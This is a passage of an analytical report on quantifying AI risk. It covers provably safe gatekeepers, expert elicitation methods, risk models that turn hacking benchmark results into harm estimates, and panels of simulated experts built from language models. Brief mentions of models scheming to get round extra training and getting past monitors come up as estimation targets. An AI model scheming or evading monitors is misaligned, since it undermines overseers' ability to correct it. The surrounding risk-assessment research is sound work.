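The advocates reply convincingly that a biosafety board, not a computer, would decide which sequences are harmless. The board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything else. That is a claim about a machine and its software, and proving it is within reach. But it guarantees much less than the 2024 paper described, which was a risk of harmful applications below a set limit. With a permitted list, the board has to judge that risk itself. It must also consider whether someone could join permitted sequences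 into a forbidden one, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait for approval.

Some other dangers have no such list. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it. A genuine photograph can deceive when someone presents it as a picture of a different event. Neither side has a formal specification for this danger, and a gatekeeper that allowed only approved sentences would make the chatbot useless.

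The critics also doubt that anyone could measure the world well enough to apply a detailed model. A Google project's map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Advocates can answer that they intend to model machines designed for the purpose, which need far fewer measurements. The gatekeeper for the tank needs only one thermometer, but the readings must be correct. Advocates therefore propose sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, so that nobody can use the keys to send false readings that look genuine. The proof then depends on a model of the sensor and of the ways someone might attack it.

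Finally, the critics predicted that AI would not help much with these problems until it was already dangerous, which has turned out to be partly wrong. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the security proofs for 123 software libraries show that writing proofs is no longer the bottleneck it was. But the prediction was mainly about models of the world, and there is less evidence against that part of it. The formal description used for Claude's verified Python interpreter could be tested on 1.7 million programs, but nobody could test a model of epidemics against that many real ones.

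No proof can make a gatekeeper restrain AI systems that don't have to go through it, and someone running a capable model on a private computer can leave it out. Advocates therefore also want to protect the targets, by building DNA synthesisers, power stations and computer networks that stay safe whichever AI system attacks them. This seems the most promising form of the proposal, because it needs proofs about machines that people design, and the owner of a synthesiser has reason to install the protection.

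### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to build a general method for producing gatekeepers. Experts in a field would work with AI systems to write a world model and a specification. An AI system would then propose a solution with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof. The programme looked for applications where the dangers are serious but the important quantities can be measured, such as running an electricity grid.

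A power grid is a much better candidate than an epidemic. Operators have decades of measurements, and the limits on voltage and line load are already defined numerically. VNN-COMP includes networks that help run power systems, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems about whether their proposed settings stay close enough to the physical limits. The people who set those problems note that the disturbances they consider do not exactly match physical laws. In real use, engineers would have to specify how quickly demand can rise on a cold evening, how often two lines fail together, and how far to trust records from before the spread of solar panels. Where records are sparse, experts would have to estimate the ranges in the world model, and the proof would be only as reliable as their estimates.

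## Experiments on structured expert elicitation

A grid engineer asked how fast demand can rise on a cold evening will probably give too narrow a range. Psychologists call this overconfidence. An overconfident expert might give ten ranges and claim to be 90% sure of each, when only four contain the true value.

People also tend to anchor, which means they start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experts can anchor on even irrelevant numbers in background information.

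In meetings, juniors also defer to seniors, and most people defer to whoever talks most. Dalkey notes in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that how forcefully people speak has very little to do with how much they know. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are also poor predictors of good estimates. Roger Cooke, who developed one of the methods described below, wrote in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. The best predictor is how well a person has done on closely related questions, but organisers rarely know this in advance.

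### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after several rounds of questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

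*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Between rounds, experts see an anonymous summary, the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Experts outside this range must defend their answers or change them. At the end, the organiser reports a summary figure, usually the median.

The median is a sensible choice when nobody knows who the best expert is. If the true value is above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is. The same applies to those who answered above the median if the true value is below it, so the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group.

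The narrowing from 50–5,000 to 167–360 does not show that the answers improved, since nobody knows the right number of bombs. Experts can agree on a wrong figure, and requiring only outliers to defend their answers pressures them to give in. Dalkey therefore tested the method on about 350 questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30, gave about 13,000 answers. Face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback improved it more often than not. The groups whose first answers were most spread out also had the largest average errors, so disagreement is a useful warning that an estimate may be wrong.

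"More often than not" is a modest result, and students guessing at almanac facts are very different from specialists judging an unprecedented danger. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND study, Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. The experiments support anonymity, but they give less reason to trust agreement. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) also found that people changed more of their answers when given a relevant fact between rounds.

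### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Its designers developed the protocol in response to Australian government requests for better decisions about biosecurity. They tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011.

Experts first study the questions and answer them privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers under code names and leads a discussion, asking, for instance, what could make the true figure very high. The experts share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

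For each quantity, the organiser asks four things in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is the best guess?
4. How sure is the expert, from 50% to 100%, that the true value is between the first two?

The extremes come first so that experts do not anchor on their own best guess. The fourth step lets experts choose ranges that feel natural to them and then say how much they trust them, which one experiment found made them less overconfident. But it also means that one person's range may be a 60% range and another's a 95% range, so the organiser rescales them all to the same level. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S the standard level, then:

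```
new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C
```

Suppose a security professional estimates that an untrained person could solve 10% to 40% of hacking puzzles, with a best guess of 20% and 60% confidence in that range. Rescaling the range to 80% confidence widens it to about 7% to 47%. The rescaling is only approximate, and the expert can correct the new range in the second round.

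In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first best guesses averaged 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. All the experts except one had started at 0.50 or below, so the median would have been no higher than 0.50 even before the discussion. Discussion improved the average almost entirely by getting one expert to reconsider a wild answer, which is useful but much easier than improving ten reasonable ones.

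In IDEA, experts answer privately both before and after they talk, so they have less reason to follow the loudest person. This makes Dalkey's finding that discussion does harm a weaker objection to the protocol than it seems. Hemming and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding a single discussion to a Delphi process made the answers more accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

In both procedures, the organiser normally gives every expert the same weight. Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them. In one study for the CDC, the American public health agency, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was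 200).

For each quantity, an expert states three values, which they believe the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula for the calibration score. Let N be the number of test questions, p the expected proportion in an interval and s the proportion that actually fell there. The mismatch D is

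```
D = 2N × (sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p))
```

An interval that contains no true values adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, D depends only on chance and roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a D at least as large as the one observed.

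For an expert with one, four, four and one true values in the four intervals, the calculation is:

```
D = 20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)
          + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05))
  = 20 × (0.069 − 0.047 − 0.047 + 0.069)
  = 0.89
```

Luck would produce a mismatch of 0.89 or more about 83% of the time, so this expert scores 0.83. Here are the results for this expert and two others:

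| Where the true value fell | Expected out of 10 | Well-calibrated expert | Overconfident expert | Expert who guesses low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| From the 5% to the 50% point | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| From the 50% to the 95% point | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mismatch D | | 0.89 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

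The overconfident expert's ranges missed the true value six times out of ten, when they should have missed it once. The last expert's ranges contained nine true values out of ten, as they should, but every true value was above the expert's middle figure, which a count of hits would not show.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert is sometimes unlucky, so over many sets of questions their scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. The difference between 0.83 and 0.4 therefore means little, but a score of 0.002 is strong evidence of poor calibration.

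Experts could protect their calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are more concentrated. Doubling this score roughly corresponds to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% points. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. In practice, calibration matters far more than information. If the overconfident expert in the table were twice as informative as the well-calibrated one, the well-calibrated expert would still get more than 99% of their combined weight.

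Trying every combination of weights could produce an even better fit to the test questions, but the resulting weights often bear little relation to how well each expert did, and experts could try to influence the result by misstating their beliefs. Under Cooke's rule, experts get the best long-run score only by stating what they really believe.

The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities, not the end points of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes in. Averaging the probabilities puts half the probability near each expert's range. In the salmonella study, the average of the experts' middle values was 533, but combining their full distributions gave a middle value close to the true 200. IDEA organisers usually average end points because the method is simple and participants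 understand it. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that it performed badly in large comparisons, and call for more research.

### How well weighted panels do

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies that had used the model since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. The studies contained 580 test questions and 530 experts. Only 140 of the experts scored above 0.05 for calibration. The other three-quarters scored too low for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. They were answering questions about their own fields, under a formal procedure run by elicitation specialists, so there is little reason to expect better calibration from an expert whom a developer consults informally. Most panels did include one or two well-calibrated experts, and the weights are meant to identify them.

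A panel whose experts are weighted by their performance on test questions will naturally do well on those questions, and organisers seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore left some test questions out when calculating the weights. In a study with ten test questions, they calculated the weights from eight and compared the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the pair. The weighted panel had the better combined score for calibration and information in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001. When Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, the weighted panel scored better in 42, a result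 with a chance of less than one in five million on the same assumption.

The weighted panels outperformed equal weights because they were more precise, not because they were better calibrated. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the earlier set of studies, they were about twice as informative. Whether the added precision justifies the lower calibration depends on the decision. A regulator who worries mainly about the worst case might reasonably prefer equal weights, because for that purpose a range that is slightly too narrow is worse than one that is too wide.

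Cooke and colleagues found that, for single best estimates, a simple average of the experts' middle values was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the weighted panel's estimate. It was 1.46 times as far from the truth as the estimate from an equally weighted panel that combined full distributions, so the equally weighted panel's errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted panel's. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which any organiser can do without test questions. Even with weighting, only 94 of 569 estimates were within 10% of the truth.

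Weighting also helps little when a panel has no good members. On the held-back questions, the weighted panels' scores were typically 2.1 times those of equally weighted panels if the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise.

### The dispute over the evidence

The main criticism came from Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the weights would help on new questions. In 2008 Clemen removed one test question at a time from each of 14 studies, recalculated the weights and checked how well the panel predicted the missing answer. Weighted panels did better in nine studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weights across 28 studies but none across 40.

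Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to weighted panels. In their example, two experts predict coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 0.8, the other 0.2. If half the tosses come up heads, the experts get equal weight and the panel's probability for heads is 0.5, which is correct. Removing one tail leaves heads in the majority, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the panel always favours the wrong outcome.

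This example is less damaging than it looks because it needs an exactly even split. With six heads and four tails, the panel still favours heads after a head is removed, so it predicts that head correctly. The better reply is that weighted panels still won 42 of 49 studies when 20% of the questions were held back, which puts them at a similar disadvantage, if there is one.

One expert may also do better than another only because of a distraction or a lucky question. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If differences between experts were just noise, the real panel's average calibration should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It was above it in 20. Some experts are evidently better at this kind of judgement than others, although Cooke and colleagues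 estimate that the differences may well be noise in about a fifth of panels.

None of this shows that skill on test questions carries over to the questions for which an organiser needs a panel. Every comparison was between two sets of test questions, both chosen because the organisers could get the answers. Cooke, who developed the method, also co-wrote both of the large comparisons of it. The data are public, so others can check them, and in most cases they would find that weighting helps. But going from a test question about last year's salmonella samples to a real question about an outbreak that has never happened requires a side-claim with its own support.

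### Elicitation in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have used such estimates in safety decisions the longest. Colson and Cooke note that one history of structured expert judgement starts with large engineering studies in 1975. The best-known American example is NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of the risk of severe accidents at five power plants. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts spent several years estimating hundreds of quantities for the study. A few years later, the Commission and the European Union jointly studied how radioactive material would spread through the air, and used 23 test questions to score the experts.

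Analysts of reactor risk break an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and a backup not starting. They estimate the probability of some steps from maintenance records, ask experts to estimate the rest, and combine the figures. People build risk models for AI in the same way. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the Commission's successful use of expert elicitation as a precedent.

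Expert elicitation succeeded in giving regulators numbers they could use, with a record of where each came from, but showing that the numbers were right is much harder. Suppose experts put the chance of a severe accident at one in 10,000 per plant per year. Five plants running for 40 years give 200 plant-years, and if the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be an 82% chance of no accident. An accident-free record is therefore weak evidence for the estimate. Regulators can check the figures for individual steps much sooner than the total, which is a good reason to break the risk down.

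Volcanologists can check their forecasts more often. During the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018, Cooke's model was a key tool for decisions about the danger. Experts' forecasts could repeatedly be compared with what happened, and the programme has produced a large record of how well each expert performed.

### Conditions for believing a panel

Panels on any subject, including AI catastrophes, can use the anonymous feedback that usually helped Dalkey's students, and panels on AI misuse already follow the IDEA protocol. But organisers cannot arrange feedback from real events. Nobody has lost control of an AI system in the way that these panels worry about, so no expert has learned from earlier wrong estimates of how likely it is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, found little data on AI-related harm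 that could validate a risk model. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk.

Experts typically estimate how likely an attacker with specified skills and a specified AI model is to succeed against a specified target. Even an actual attack would be weak evidence of whether an estimate was right because, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, one success or failure is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

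AI catastrophe panels also mostly lack relevant test questions. An organiser could ask cybersecurity experts how many hospitals reported ransomware attacks last year. A good score would show that they know about ordinary crime and are honest about their uncertainty, but it would be weak evidence that they can judge the risk of attacks using abilities no model has yet had. Organisers can also score forecasts of benchmark results within months, but experts may predict those results well and still misjudge the harm that follows. For loss of control, the nearest questions with answers are probably about unpublished experiments, such as how often a model got past a monitor in a company's own tests. Cooke and colleagues recommend finding questions this way, by asking which feasible experiments resemble the one that nobody can run.

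Panels also need members who think differently, since errors cancel only if people are wrong in different directions. Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 people who vary in age, background and specialism, and find little gain in accuracy beyond the first 6 to 12. AI panels can only partly achieve this diversity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a shortage of people who know both AI and the particular danger. Those who do often read the same research and may share its mistakes, so even a panel of 20 can agree closely and be wrong.

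An expert panel on AI can record its reasons, which is especially useful because AI changes so quickly. Lorenz and Fritz put the length of a three-round Delphi study at three to four months, and a developer may release a new model in that time. If the experts wrote down what they based each estimate on, the organiser can find the estimates that depended on the old model's limits and ask about those again.

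## Panels that turn benchmark results into risk estimates

When an AI model solves 60% of the puzzles in a hacking benchmark, its developer learns something about the model's abilities but not how much more ransomware to expect. That also depends on how many criminals use the model, how often they attack, how well their victims defend themselves and what each attack costs. Few published risk models connect benchmark results to harm, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI. Some researchers have asked panels of experts to estimate how much harm would follow if a model could solve puzzles of a given difficulty.

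American nuclear regulators once had a similar problem. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a 2026 summary by a team at SaferAI, describes how they used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, so regulators had to argue that a meltdown was improbable, which required estimating its probability. The first study to do so, WASH-1400 in 1975, drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such an event. The SaferAI team hopes that early risk models for AI will be useful in the same way, even if their total risk estimates are wrong.

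### A pilot on one step of an attack

Murray and colleagues first tried this approach in early 2025. In their scenario, criminals send targeted emails to staff at a large American company, get into its systems, install malware, and steal data or demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the malware step would succeed. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that chance at 25% without AI.

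The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles, the easiest solved in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a revised estimate.

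The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven completed the exercise, and the researchers later left out answers from two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups. These are the individual estimates after discussion for the first four puzzles:

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
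| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that could solve the harder puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. Overall, Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

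Before discussing the fourth puzzle, the members of Group A answered 40%, 55% and 60%. Discussion brought them closer together but no closer to Group B. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have reported close agreement on either 58% or 33%, and nobody would have known that an equally qualified group could agree on the other figure.

Some of the disagreement arose because the question left out details. Experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Several noticed that a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not help much, because the experts disagreed about what the puzzles showed. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a realistic task would help more.

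### A ransomware model with its numbers

The full method covers a whole attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to build nine risk models, one for each type of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

```
expected harm per year = number of attackers
                         × attacks per attacker per year
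                         × chance that an attack succeeds
                         × damage per successful attack
```

In one of the nine, criminal groups break into small companies through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They copy the companies' data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The groups are at level three of a five-level scale that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states.

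The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using incident reports and case studies, and had an expert check the figures. Lorenz and Fritz, who later repeated the exercise with language models, report that the starting values included 10 groups each making 200 attempts per year. Thirty per cent of victims paid, at an average of $550,000 each.

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving from one machine to another. They kept only the tactics whose failure would end the attack. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, and the model multiplies these probabilities, so small changes compound. If an attack has seven steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 80% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds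 rises from 21% to 48%.

Next, the researchers matched each factor to whichever of two benchmarks seemed more relevant. They used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve breaking into real software. BountyBench consists of 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers chose five tasks from each benchmark to represent five levels of ability. The ransomware model has ten factors that needed estimates, so each expert gave 50 estimates, one for each factor at each level. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert gave 200 numbers and 50 written reasons per round. If every factor had depended on both benchmarks, each expert would have needed to give 250 estimates, because each factor would have had 25 combinations of levels.

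The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. After two rounds, the nine experts' median estimates for the highest level of ability were 30 groups and 400 attempts per group. Simply multiplying those medians gives 12,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000.

The researchers combined the estimates by simulation, because multiplying best guesses ignores how lopsided the ranges are. If an expert's best guess is 30 groups, with a range of 10 to 200, the average under the formula they used is (10 + 4 × 30 + 200)/6, or 55. Each run of the simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a spread of possible totals. Using one expert per run matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

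### How far the results can be trusted

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For quantities, the differences grew with the difficulty of the task. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for the same factor without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer at all five levels.

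Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as they might if they suspected they were wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This suggests that the same width of range meant different things to different experts, though it doesn't show who was right.

Of the nine risk models, only the one for ransomware attacks on small companies used human estimates throughout. In the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated AI's effect by playing five different experts. With the AI systems of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two: espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder these attackers and might mislead them. But part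 of the fall came from the method, because the language model often replaced starting estimates that had long upper tails with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

Phishing by amateurs showed the largest rise. This result may well be right, but it depends almost entirely on the language model's prior assumptions about phishing, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

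Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and list their limitations at length. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so the starting values are uncertain. The models assume that criminals can get round an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not respond. They treat each step as either a success or a failure, handle rare but enormous losses poorly, and cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

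These limits would matter in a safety case. In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model could support the claim that a developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards. The nine models cannot yet support the "estimated" part of that claim. Reviewers can better use them to see which assumptions matter most, such as the number of attackers, on which the experts disagreed widely.

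### Narrow questions or one broad question

In a discussion published with *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argued that organisers should describe a new AI model to experts and ask directly how much damage it will do in a year. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and defenders spend more when they are losing money. An expert can account for both effects, but the risk model treats its factors as independent. The critic also doubted that benchmark scores help much in predicting the impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

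The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down produced better estimates. Experts who answer the broad question may also be imagining quite different scenarios. The team accepted that the biggest drawback of its models for now was probably that they treat attackers and defenders as static.

The critic also had a good answer to the point that panels agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together. The organiser decided how to combine them, so the risk model hides that disagreement. The best test would be to ask the same experts for both the factors and the total, then compare their total with the model's. The SaferAI team wants to do this but has lacked the time and money. Until someone does,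 a risk model's total deserves less confidence than the estimates that went into it.

GovAI built a model with fewer parts for destructive worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. It separates what attackers can do from what they are willing to do and how much damage results. Its one main bottleneck is the development of rare exploits that spread through widely used software without anyone clicking anything. This makes the model easier to update, because a reviewer knows which ability to watch. GovAI ran its pilot survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so the answers may already need updating.

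### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow, and the nine cyber models needed thousands of estimates. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues had already tried replacing human experts with a Delphi panel of 50 simulated members. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with prompts that assigned them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The members answered in up to five rounds, and the final average gave more weight to those whose answers changed least between rounds. Unlike Cooke's weights, these reward a simulated expert for giving consistent answers, even if the answers are wrong.

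Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions had all appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who in some cases had over six months' more information.

Good calibration doesn't show that the panel could distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. To show that it was more accurate, Barrett and colleagues would also have needed a score that rewards high probabilities for events that happen and low ones for events that don't. They found weak evidence that the panel's members tended to disagree more on questions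 the panel got wrong.

They then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case template would hold. They ran the panel ten times, and the figures after ± show how much the answer varied between runs:

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
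| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers cannot see all the ways others enhance a model | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme to get round extra training | 19% ± 5 |

The first seven estimates are so close together that the panel hardly distinguished between the defeaters. They are also hard to interpret, because some serious attacks certainly stay undisclosed. The 69% estimate could therefore be far too low, or the panel could have been answering a narrower question that nobody wrote down. Unlike the Metaculus questions, the defeater questions have no date or rule for settling them, so success on Metaculus is weak evidence that the panel can answer them.

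The low figure for scheming deserves particular caution. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, before researchers published most of their experiments on the subject. All 50 panellists were also the same AI model, answering a question about how AI models behave, so any bias it had on this point would have affected every answer.

### How Scalable Delphi tests a simulated panel

In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz designed more demanding tests for a method they call Scalable Delphi. Nobody knows the true answers to the questions that matter, so they chose tests that a bad panel would fail. A good panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. They also compared the panel's answers and reasoning with those of human panels, as weaker support.

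For the first test, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from three hacking benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's score, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked the panel to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other scores. Memory does not explain this accuracy, because when the models were asked to recall Cybench scores without any other information, their errors were about three to four times as large.

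For the second test, the researchers replaced the names of the agents and benchmarks with neutral labels. On Cybench the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A panellist with no other information would be expected to guess close to the average of the visible scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it, so the guesses move slightly in the opposite direction to the hidden scores, and the correlation is negative. When the names were visible, the panels were evidently using what they knew about the agents.

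These results are good, but they are for predicting one benchmark score from others. A risk model also requires estimating crimes from scores, and the two human groups in the pilot disagreed about that step. The simulated experts were overconfident even on the easier task of predicting scores. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Simulated and human panels compared

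Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the pilot study with simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement does not show that GPT-5.1's estimates were accurate, because if Group B was right, they were as wrong as Group A's. The simulated panels differed most from the humans on the Unbreakable puzzle, where they estimated 51–61%. The human experts had suspected that this puzzle was slow rather than hard, and gave lower estimates.

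On the ransomware model, simulated panels generally came close to the humans for probabilities. Murray and colleagues found that their Claude Sonnet 4.5 panel was within 6% on average and never off by more than 15%. For quantities the results were much worse. These are the median estimates at the highest level of ability in Lorenz and Fritz's experiment:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
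|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

One simulated panel therefore implies 19 times as many attacks as the other. Their written reasons do not explain the difference, since both mention the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave quantities up to 70% lower than the human experts did, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was in places less than a tenth of theirs. A simulated panel can thus estimate more or less risk than a human one, depending on which language model plays the experts.

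The assigned roles affected the estimates far less than the underlying models did, and telling a language model that it is a former intelligence analyst does not give it an analyst's experience. In the first round, estimates from two simulated experts with different roles but the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from experts with the same role but different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists had seen a summary of each other's answers, the average differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

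The same pattern appeared outside computing. Lorenz and Fritz used two simulated panels to repeat a study in which glaciologists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 with high warming, the glaciologists' median estimate was 120 mm, while both simulated panels gave about 65 mm.

### Reproducibility and shared errors

Barrett and colleagues argue that outsiders find it hard to trust subjective probabilities that nobody can reproduce. A simulated panel gives much the same answer each time, and anyone can inspect the prompts, which is an advantage over asking a developer's staff how confident they feel. But repeatability shows only that the answer does not depend much on chance.

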